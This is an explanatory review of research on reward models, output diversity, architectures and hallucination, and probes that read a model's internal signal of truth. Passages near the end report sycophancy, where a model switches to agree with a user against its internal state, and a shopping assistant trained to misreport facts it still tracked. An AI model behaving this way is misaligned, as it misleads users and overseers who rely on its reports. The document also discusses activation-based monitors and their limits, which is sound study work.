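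Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of the votes against each rival, so its average score is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so it averages 70%. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most raters prefer A. If the 60 raters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 40%, C's would be 50%, and A would win. Raters who understand the system therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

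Comparisons also omit how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information mildly annoys 80 students, a loss of 1 point each, and benefits the other 20 by 20 points each. Mentioning the grant then gives a net benefit of 400 − 80 = 320 points, but the answer that omits it wins by 80 votes to 20.

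Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, so more raters would not solve the problem. Asking people to rate how much each answer helps them could solve it, if everyone used the scale in the same way. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong feelings may let a small group with extreme preferences prevail.

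As a remedy, they propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless it was, without labels showing which standard each rater had used. Differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness ratings and 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% when it was trained on both. The lower figure revealed a conflict between the two standards that a single score would hide, though developers would still have to decide how to resolve it.

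### Where variety disappears, and whether training can restore it

Training stages other than preference training can also narrow a model's answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3 7B trained from the same base model. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how this variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

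| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The Think version, which writes a chain of thought, learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this narrow source explains its large early loss of variety. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested topics, it lost 78% of its variety, and making it answer without a chain of thought did not restore any. All the versions have the same architecture and began with the same weights, so attention cannot explain why one kept 93% of its variety and another 34%. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers to maths and coding problems, so not all of it was valuable.

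Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that narrow answers are not an inherent limitation of language models. They measure the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. For a 60–40 split this is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and for a 98–2 split it is 0.96. On three large social surveys, three of the four small models typically scored between 1.6 and 2.9 times the human level before fine-tuning. With enough fine-tuning on people's survey answers, all four came close to the human level. But a model that reversed the 60–40 split would also score 0.52, so a model can match the human score without giving each answer as often as people do.

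Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small Llama model on the shares of Americans who gave each answer in opinion polls. The average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on questions the model had not encountered. Improvement on one topic carried over to another only if the two were related. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

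Training on broader data may work better. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from more than 40 sources, chosen because people or random processes give varied answers. On a set of international survey questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers was 0.094 for the base version of Google's Gemma-3-12B and 0.270 for the ordinary assistant version. Their method reduced it to 0.077, slightly better than the base model. The resulting models were generally worse than ordinary assistants at tasks with one correct answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model for Overton pluralism, which means presenting several perspectives.

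### Whose decisions, and whose opinions?

The main objections to learning answers from people are about the human data and how developers use it, not about the attention mechanism. They would apply equally to a state-space model trained on the same ratings.

A model trained on past decisions also learns the bias in them. If a scholarship committee has long undervalued applicants from poor schools, a model that predicts its decisions perfectly will undervalue those applicants too. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) extends the objection to surveys. Inequality shapes the distribution of opinion, so a model that copies that distribution may reproduce old exclusions while appearing neutral.

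Defenders can reply that a record of decisions at least lets developers measure the bias, and that developers need not copy it. In their roadmap, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues suggest choosing a "jury" of people to represent and stating how to combine their verdicts, for example by maximising the jury's average satisfaction or that of its least satisfied member. But calling a past decision biased requires a standard that the decisions don't provide. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that judgement is only a pattern in past decisions. It matters less if developers also use principles that people have stated and defended.

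Critics also object that a model can match people's answers without judging the question. If 60% of raters choose A, a model that picks A at random 60% of the time matches that share without weighing any reasons. A model can even predict individual decisions correctly using a poor method. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one domain, models had similar accuracy although some followed the organisation's way of deciding much more closely than others.

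Supporters of pluralism can accept this, because a model can report how people differ, as a pollster does, without judging anything. Those who claim that a model can learn judgement need a stricter test than accuracy. One such test is to change one feature of a case and check whether the model's verdict changes when the experts' verdict does. Passing would still not satisfy critics who think that judgement requires feeling or a personal stake.

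Finally, somebody has to choose whose opinions count. A general assistant could reflect the views of the world's population, the user's own community or experts on the subject, and these groups often disagree. An average can also hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one with 80% support for a proposal and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two figures misrepresents both groups but still matches the overall average of 50%.

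Wu and Bodhwani answer that anyone who claims to represent people's views should name the population and report results for its subgroups. This lets others criticize the choice of whose views to represent, but it doesn't settle whose views those should be. Steerable pluralism leaves much of that choice to users, though developers still decide which perspectives a model will refuse to adopt. Overton pluralism avoids weighting views by popularity, but it needs a threshold for what counts as reasonable. A threshold that is too low presents fringe claims as equal to well-supported ones, while one that is too high excludes minority views again.

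## Whether other architectures make fewer false statements

If the transformer architecture causes false statements, a model with a different architecture should make fewer of them after training on the same data. Most comparisons cannot test this because the data differ too. For example, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (2025) reports 47% accuracy for a Qwen2.5 transformer, 36% for the state-space model Mamba2, and 49% for Falcon-H1, a hybrid of the two designs. Three teams trained these models on different text, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

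### The same training data with and without attention

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared two existing families of models. Pythia models use attention, while Mamba models carry a fixed-size running state. The test is fairer because both families learned from the same public collection of text, the Pile, with the same tokenizer. The models formed five pairs of similar size, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters (weights).

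The largest pair of models answered 200 SimpleQA questions about obscure facts. Each model got 3 right, and both gave false answers to 182 of the questions. Removing attention did not prevent false answers, but with nearly every answer wrong, this test could not have detected a moderate difference between the architectures.

Sadi and colleagues also asked for 111 better-known facts, such as capitals, currencies and chemical symbols. On these easier questions, Mamba gave more correct answers than the transformer in every pair, with 103 against 95 at 2.8 billion parameters and 97 against 27 at around one billion. The difference may not be due to attention, because the two families also differ in their training settings and in other parts of each layer.

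### A false line in the text

The main experiment tested how models answer when the prompt contains a falsehood. For example, a model read a text stating that Sydney is the capital of Australia, among unrelated true statements, and then had to name the capital. Each of the 111 facts appeared in texts of 9 and 31 lines, with the false line at the beginning, middle or end, making 666 items per model.

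| Parameters (Pythia / Mamba) | Falsehood repeated, of 666 (Pythia / Mamba) | Repeated in 31-line texts when both models knew the fact (Pythia / Mamba) |
|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 / 427 | 92% / 32% |
| 1B / 790M | 653 / 542 | 94% / 51% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 / 186 | 97% / 26% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 / 566 | 95% / 75% |

In the largest pair of models, there were 90 items on which Pythia repeated the falsehood and Mamba did not, and 6 on which only Mamba repeated it. A split this uneven would almost never occur by chance.

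Sadi and colleagues checked whether models only seemed to resist falsehoods because they missed the line containing them. They planted true statements about facts that a model had got wrong without the text. With 31-line texts, Mamba-790M answered 14 out of 14 correctly and Mamba-2.8B 7 out of 8, so both could usually find the line. The smallest pair of models often couldn't, and the researchers did not interpret its results. The last column of the table includes only facts that both models got right without the text, so knowing more facts can't explain Mamba's resistance there.

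Whether "Sydney" is an error here depends on whether answers are judged by faithfulness to the text or by factual accuracy. Each prompt began with two worked examples that included an instruction to answer only from the text. Pythia followed this instruction and Mamba often failed to, but Mamba did better on factual accuracy. In an assistant that searches the web, a strong tendency to follow the text would help when a page corrects the model's outdated knowledge and do harm when the page is wrong.

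Some of Mamba's resistance may still come from failing to pick up the planted falsehood. Mamba-2.8B repeated the falsehood in 94% of 9-line texts but only 76% of 31-line texts, and least often when the line was in the middle. It may have found a planted line when it had no other answer, but missed it more often when it had one. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, found a mechanism that could contribute. They gave larger Mamba models a name to look for, then a long phone book. The models often failed to recall the number, but marking the right entry with one word in front of it more than doubled one model's accuracy. Mamba has gates that control how strongly each token changes its running state. Without the marker, the information that an entry mattered often reached the gates only after layers that were important for storing the number.

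Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, also found that small transformers and small Mamba models retrieve items from a text differently. The transformers first stored each association at the position of the item to be retrieved, then looked it up from a later layer. Mamba usually did both jobs within a single layer and was slightly less reliable. These findings make it plausible that architecture affects how a model uses its prompt, but they don't explain why Mamba-1.4B repeated only 186 falsehoods while Mamba-2.8B, which has the same architecture, repeated 566.

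### Twenty tasks and an apparent contradiction

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compared a much wider range of models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on 20 tasks. Overall, neither transformers nor models with recurrent layers hallucinated more. Recurrent and hybrid models did worse on PopQA, which asks about little-known subjects. They did better on MemoTrap, which asks for an unusual ending to a well-known proverb to test whether models recite the familiar ending instead.

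In *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent models may rely less on memory and more on context. Sadi and colleagues found that Mamba relied less on context than Pythia did. But Huang and colleagues' full results include the same Pythia and Mamba models, which do not follow the general pattern. In the table, the transformer's score comes first in each pair.

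| Pair | PopQA | MemoTrap | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B / FalconMamba-7B | 17.5 / 0.7 | 38.9 / 58.8 | 58.7 / 64.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B / Jamba (hybrid) | 31.9 / 0.4 | 36.1 / 69.3 | 79.2 / 58.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B / Mamba-2.8B | 6.0 / 11.9 | 51.0 / 47.3 | 27.4 / 36.7 |

Pythia scored higher on MemoTrap in all five matched pairs, and Mamba scored at least as high on PopQA. So where the two studies tested the same models, the transformers followed the context more in both. Huang and colleagues suggest that the general pattern appears only with more training, since Pythia and Mamba were trained on 300 billion tokens and the other models on over a trillion. That may be right, but the models in the other pairs were also trained on different data, which could equally have produced the pattern.

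The very low PopQA scores probably don't measure knowledge alone. FalconMamba got less than 1% on PopQA but beat Falcon on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. TriviaQA prompts included worked examples that showed how to answer. PopQA counted only exact matches, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct but in the wrong form.

The kind of conflict also matters, so a tendency measured with one kind may not carry over to another. MemoTrap sets an instruction against a memorised phrase, while Sadi and colleagues set a planted statement against a stored fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two earlier studies. In one, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time when researchers swapped a name in a passage. In the other, models followed a fluent passage supporting the false answer 96% of the time.

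To control for training data, Huang and colleagues also replaced a quarter or half of the attention layers in Llama-3-8B with Mamba layers. For comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers to an untrained state, then trained the new layers in both versions on the same text. With a quarter of the layers changed, average factuality was 43.2 with fresh attention and 42.9 with Mamba. With half changed, it was 39.0 and 39.1. Faithfulness was initially about 4 points higher with Mamba, but after the same instruction tuning the two versions were within half a point of each other. This is good evidence that, at this scale, choosing Mamba over attention layers made little difference to factuality, though every version kept at least half of the original attention layers.

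### A hybrid trained on trillions of tokens

Pythia and Mamba are small, old models. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Olmo Hybrid*. They replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in the Olmo 3 7B design with recurrent ones and trained the resulting model on up to 6 trillion tokens. Mamba shares the transformer's theoretical limit on one forward pass, but the recurrent layers they chose can track changes of state that attention alone cannot.

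The hybrid did slightly better on questions of fact. Before post-training, it scored 64.0 against 60.3 on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and 34.8 against 32.5 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. PopQA scores are available at three stages of post-training:

| Stage | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chains of thought | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 16.5 | 16.8 |
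| Preference tuning | 20.7 | 21.0 |

These results don't suggest that recurrent layers make a model worse at rare facts, or that they solve the problem, since the hybrid still failed on 75% to 83% of the PopQA questions. The comparison is close but not exact, because some of the later training data differed, including the data for the first stage in the table. The scores also don't distinguish false answers from abstentions.

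Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, found that the hybrid on average gave the actual next token about 4% more probability than Olmo 3 when that token belonged to a content word, such as a noun or verb, and about 2% more for words such as "of" and "the". The advantage nearly vanished when the text repeated a long phrase from earlier in the document, which attention can look up directly. These gains are relative, so a 4% gain would raise a date's probability from 1% to only about 1.04%.

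### Do errors compound?

Mamba and Olmo Hybrid still write one token at a time. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that this is the real flaw. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the slide on which he set out the argument. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

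P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has about a 0.004% chance. Training can reduce e, but the chance still falls towards zero as answers get longer.

The algebra is right, so the dispute is about the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and a model can never recover from an error. LeCun's slide states the independence assumption, and he called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

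Miranda's alternative allows for recovery. Suppose a model on the right track leaves it with probability e at each token, and a model off the track returns with probability r. In a long answer, departures and returns balance, so the chance of being on track settles at

r / (e + r)

If e is 1% and r is 10%, this is 91%, however long the answer is. That figure matters for a mathematics problem in which the model may find and fix a mistake before giving its final answer. It is less reassuring for a biography, where a false date in the second sentence remains false even if everything after it is true.

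Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, instead question the assumption that the error rate is constant. They argue that most tokens are nearly certain given the text so far, and that errors are concentrated in a small number of key tokens, such as the one that determines which name the answer gives. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and no errors elsewhere, it is correct with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Their model combines findings from other studies, and nobody has yet fitted it to data from a single test.

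On the rotation task, errors did not build up in the small transformers that wrote out each step, but Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 62% for four rotations to 29% for eight. LeCun's formula, which assumes that errors are independent and permanent, predicts a smaller fall, to about 38% (0.62²).

### What happens after the first wrong fact

Sadi and colleagues' second study tested how one false statement leads to others. They put 200 SimpleQA questions to three assistants: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. In 111 of the 600 answers, the model made a false claim and then at least one further claim that built on it. For example, a model might name the wrong winner of a prize and then describe that person's career. The researchers replaced the first false claim with the correct fact and had the model continue from there.

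The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Two controls count against the apparent explanation that the model had learned the correct information but its own mistake led to further errors. When the researchers inserted a different wrong fact, 60.8% of the continuations were free of errors, compared with 54.6% after the correct fact, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they asked each question again on its own, the models correctly answered only 2 of the 111 items.

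So these answers usually went wrong because the model lacked the fact, as the statistical account of hallucination predicts for obscure subjects. Commitment may then have added more false claims, but the experiment probably overstates its effect. The researchers had selected answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims, so a fresh continuation would probably contain fewer errors whatever fact came first. Sampling several new continuations from the original wrong fact would show how much of the drop came from this selection.

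None of the 111 original answers contained a correction, so Miranda's recovery rate was close to zero on these questions. Recovery requires either the missing knowledge or an outside check, such as a search or a program that tests each step of a proof. The result may be different for facts that a model has learned. Sadi and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested such facts and found that models supported an early mistake with claims that the same models rejected when asked about them separately.

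### Models that do not write from left to right

If writing from left to right causes errors, diffusion language models should avoid some of them. These models start with a blank or scrambled answer and fill it in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. The models in these experiments still use attention, the transformer's main mechanism, so the experiments test the effect of writing order rather than the effect of attention.

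*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two diffusion models with conventional counterparts. LLaDA-8B has a similar architecture to Llama-3-8B, and Dream-7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, so Dream should have had much the same knowledge as Qwen. Of the short factual questions they answered, the diffusion models got a larger share wrong (95% for LLaDA against 86% for Llama, and 93% for Dream against 89% for Qwen). They were also more likely to accept questions about things that don't exist.

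Guo and Tan attribute part of the gap to these models' inability to change a token once they have filled it in. An early error therefore affects everything that follows, much as it does in left-to-right writing. The test required the models to fill in up to 1,024 positions at once, which their training had not prepared them for. Newer methods that allow editing might do better.

Results for models that describe pictures are mixed. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured what share of the objects a model mentioned were not in the picture. The diffusion model Dream-VL had the lowest rate of the models tested, 11.7%, compared with 14.0% for the conventional Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Another diffusion model, Dimple, did much worse than a conventional model trained on the same data. Dimple's rate was 19.6% with its usual method and 16.2% when it wrote from left to right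 with the same weights.

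## Whether models carry an internal signal of truth

Changing the architecture made little difference to how often models state falsehoods, but researchers can't tell from a false answer whether the model lacked the right information or failed to use it. If a model tracks only what sounds plausible, nothing inside it should distinguish true statements from equally plausible false ones. Researchers can test this on open models because they can read every number in a forward pass.

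### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers run the model on statements that they have labelled true or false, save h, the transformer's running list of numbers, at one layer and position (often the final full stop), and fit a simple classifier to the saved lists. The model's own weights don't change. A linear probe computes

p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets w and b. The list w can be pictured as a direction in space, and the further a statement lies along it, the more probably true the probe rates it. Hence the common talk of a "truth direction".

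A probe that works on new statements shows that the hidden state h contains something that distinguishes true statements from false ones, but that may not be truth itself. If the true statements in the training set are shorter, more common online or more widely believed, the probe may be detecting one of those features instead. To find out, researchers need to test the probe on statements for which that feature is not correlated with truth. An accurate probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers. To test that, researchers have to alter h and see whether the answer changes.

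### A search without labels

People can't label statements whose truth they don't know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a truth direction using logic alone. Their method writes out each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals?" answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". It subtracts the average of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" give nothing away, and trains a probe to minimise

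[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probe's probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. The first term is zero when they add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that gives both versions 50%.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, but left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The probe scored 61.7% on GPT-J, the only model that generated text from left to right, as today's assistants do. That is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Several of the datasets also had little to do with facts, such as those for classifying reviews as positive or negative, or articles by topic.

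Burns and colleagues then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This hurt only one model, UnifiedQA, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's internal state seems to have stayed right while its answers went wrong. The drop may have come from the prompt's odd format rather than the falsehoods in it, since they found that correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

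*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) describes a deeper problem with the training formula, which is that it cannot distinguish knowledge from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 whenever most people would answer "Yes", and the reverse whenever most would answer "No". Both terms would then be zero, whether or not most people are right. The paper also found that methods that ignore the logic of negation performed about as well. Burns and colleagues' own figures are consistent with this, since clustering the same data scored 70.2%.

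### True statements that sound wrong

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested an early probe in 2023 and found that it failed on statements containing the word "not". This failure would be expected if the probe had learned which words usually go together rather than how to recognise truth.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this objection with simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and their negations. For the plain statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability that Llama-2-70B gave the text was 0.85. For the negated ones it was −0.63, and for negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words it was −0.89. The correlation is negative because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A probe that detected only plausibility would therefore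 tend to label true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

True and false statements nevertheless separated clearly in the larger models, and the separation became more general as model size increased. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that pointed towards truth for "x is larger than y" pointed towards falsehood for "x is smaller than y", whereas in the 70-billion-parameter model the same direction pointed towards truth for both. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models, and the early layers of large ones, may encode something like "these words are closely associated", and that a more abstract notion appears only in larger models and later layers.

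They also tested whether the model uses this information. They gave Llama-2-13B a prompt that ended by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. Then they ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and copied h from the second run into the first, one position and layer at a time. Copying h at the city's name pushed the answer towards "TRUE", as expected, and so did copying it at the end of the sentence, where the model seems to store a summary of the whole statement. They could also make models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by shifting h along a suitable direction. The most effective direction was also the simplest, the average h for true statements minus the average for false ones.

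Marks and Tegmark's results are good evidence against the claim that models track only plausibility. However, the two researchers deliberately chose facts that the models had almost certainly learned, so their results don't show whether models also track the truth of obscure facts, such as a little-known person's birthday.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that next-token prediction produces a truth signal because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that gets one capital city wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong, so a model predicts better if it detects the first error. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text with this property. It quickly memorised individual facts, but its internal representations of true and false statements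 separated only much later. If real models acquire the signal in the same way, they should represent a misconception as true when it appears mostly on otherwise accurate pages.

### Whether probes work on new material

Levinstein and Herrmann argue more broadly that probes fail to generalise, and later work partly supports them. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and moving to a different collection of exam questions still caused probes to fail on medical questions. Changing the linguistic register affected them much less.

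Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of right and wrong conduct. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on, and the probes also transferred well between the five kinds. They failed almost completely on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophancy, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie.

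A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists, but that narrow training data are not enough to identify it. *The Truth Was Never Gone*, another 2026 paper, makes the related point that a probe can fail even when another probe could recover the information it was meant to read. So the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann describe don't prove that a general signal is missing. They remain a practical problem, because nobody can collect labelled examples of every situation in advance. The general direction may also have little effect on the model's answers. Pushing the model along it slightly lowered its confidence in correct answers, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of statement raised it.

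Statements written by researchers are also easier to sort into true and false than a model's own answers. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained probes to predict whether a model had answered correctly, using seven question sets and 19 ways of summarising the model's internal activity. Simple linear probes on raw activity were hard to beat when the test questions came from the same set as the training questions, and 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to train a useful probe. Performance dropped on other question sets, most of all when the format changed, such as from open questions to multiple choice. It dropped less for probes that used more compressed summaries, such as the probabilities of the top few tokens.

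The hardest test used texts that the models wrote about 500 people, places, books and other subjects. Srey and colleagues split these texts into individual claims and applied probes trained only on the short questions. The probes still detected some signal, but several combinations of probe and subject performed close to chance. For two of the three models, measures that need no training, such as the probability of the text, often did as well as the probes or better.

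Surface features are a likely cause of poor transfer. If a model's correct answers tend to be shorter in one dataset, a probe may learn to detect length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was correct. Correct and wrong answers got each word equally often, so the probe could not make this prediction from length alone. The table shows the AUROC of their probes and ordinary ones, all trained on TriviaQA.

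| Model | Tested on TriviaQA (new method / ordinary) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

The new probes transferred better in five of the six cases. Bhandari and colleagues take this to show that the models carry a signal of correctness free of surface cues, but the design does not rule out such cues. Length alone is useless to a probe, but a flexible probe can combine it with the added word, predicting a match for short answers when the word is "True" and for long answers when it is "False". The transfer to new datasets is better evidence than the balancing, though the signal there is still modest, since guessing would give 0.5.

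Srey and colleagues also found that more complex probes usually transferred worse, while Bhandari and colleagues found that they transferred better than linear ones in five of six cases. The added word may explain the difference, because whether "False" is the right verdict depends on the combination of the word and the answer, and a linear probe can't compute that combination unless the model has already done so. Complex probes may have done better because of how the task was set up rather than how models store correctness.

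### Truth or general acceptance

Most of these experiments can't rule out that probes detect what people generally accept rather than what is true, because a statement such as "Tokyo is in Japan" is both true and almost universally accepted. Ying and colleagues' results give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Their probes, trained on ordinary facts, also picked out ethical examples describing conduct that people generally recognise as right, such as telling a jury the correct information. Probes that detected general acceptance would do the same.

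Distinguishing a signal of truth from a signal of general acceptance requires cases where the two differ, such as popular misconceptions that the model's training data also contain enough information to correct. If h classified such a misconception as false, general acceptance could not explain the result. No such test is possible for contested questions. A probe trained to recognise "correct" answers about vegetarianism, for example, would learn the labellers' opinions.

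### When the internal signal and the answer differ

Models sometimes give a false answer even though their internal state favours the right one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues had models answer the same question many times and used a probe to choose among the answers. On some questions a model was nearly always wrong, yet the probe picked out the right answer on the rare occasions when it appeared. Missing knowledge can't fully explain these errors, and better training or a better way of choosing answers might reduce them. But like other probes trained on a single dataset, this one transferred poorly to other datasets, which makes it harder to say how common such errors are.

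Sycophancy provides a more controlled example. Ying and colleagues recorded Llama's answers to multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with a made-up biography in which a user, for example one with a PhD, stated a preferred answer. They compared cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where it kept its own. Ordinary truth probes could barely distinguish the two, but a probe trained on such cases could do so almost perfectly. The model's internal state therefore differs when it switches to agree with the user, even though the text may not show this. The experiment measures departure from the model's first answer, which may itself have been wrong.

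Post-training seems to widen this gap. When Ying and colleagues applied probes trained on other kinds of truth to sycophantic answers, the AUROC was 0.74 for the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 for the chat version, which has the same architecture. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant provides similar evidence, since it still tracked the facts after being trained to misreport them.

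### Why an unfamiliar name can be safer than a familiar one

A model can avoid inventing an answer if it has a signal of whether it has the relevant fact. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, describes such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a substitute made of "features", units that each tend to stand for one recognisable thing, and traced how the features influence each other.

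Researchers found that a language model they studied declines to answer by default. When a user asks a question, a group of features that leads to "I can't answer that" switches on. A familiar name activates other features that suppress the refusal, so the model answers. It answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, because nothing suppresses the default. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

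The model can invent an answer when it recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact. Its refusal mechanism responds to how familiar the subject is, when it should respond to whether the model has the fact. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and the model then produced a plausible title.

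Kalai and colleagues' statistical theory predicts errors about facts that are rare in the training data, but does not explain which of those facts an assistant is most likely to get wrong. The familiar-name mechanism suggests that an assistant will avoid many of these errors when the person is also unfamiliar, and will be most at risk with obscure facts about people who appear often in the data. It also attributes the errors to something training can change, since a base model would not be expected to refuse by default. The evidence comes from one model and a few prompts, so other assistants may work differently.

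### Reading internal activity in late 2026

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader tool, developed at Anthropic, that uses two further copies of the model. One turns h into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild h from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt h is close to the original, and the finished versions recover 60% to 80% of the variation in h.

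In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot. At the end of the first line, the description of the model's internal state already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, converted both versions back to numbers, and shifted the model's internal state in the direction of the difference. The ending changed as intended about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced what the model wrote.

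The descriptions contain false statements. When a text is about a dynasty, for instance, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Training rewards only good reconstruction, so it does not directly penalise invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that a claim is more trustworthy when it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. They read the descriptions for themes and check important findings by other means. This works for an investigator who has time for those checks, but it is a poor way to verify a single fact such as a date.

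Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how models work, and now focuses on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become a less useful guide to how models work. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its working. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey wrote that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

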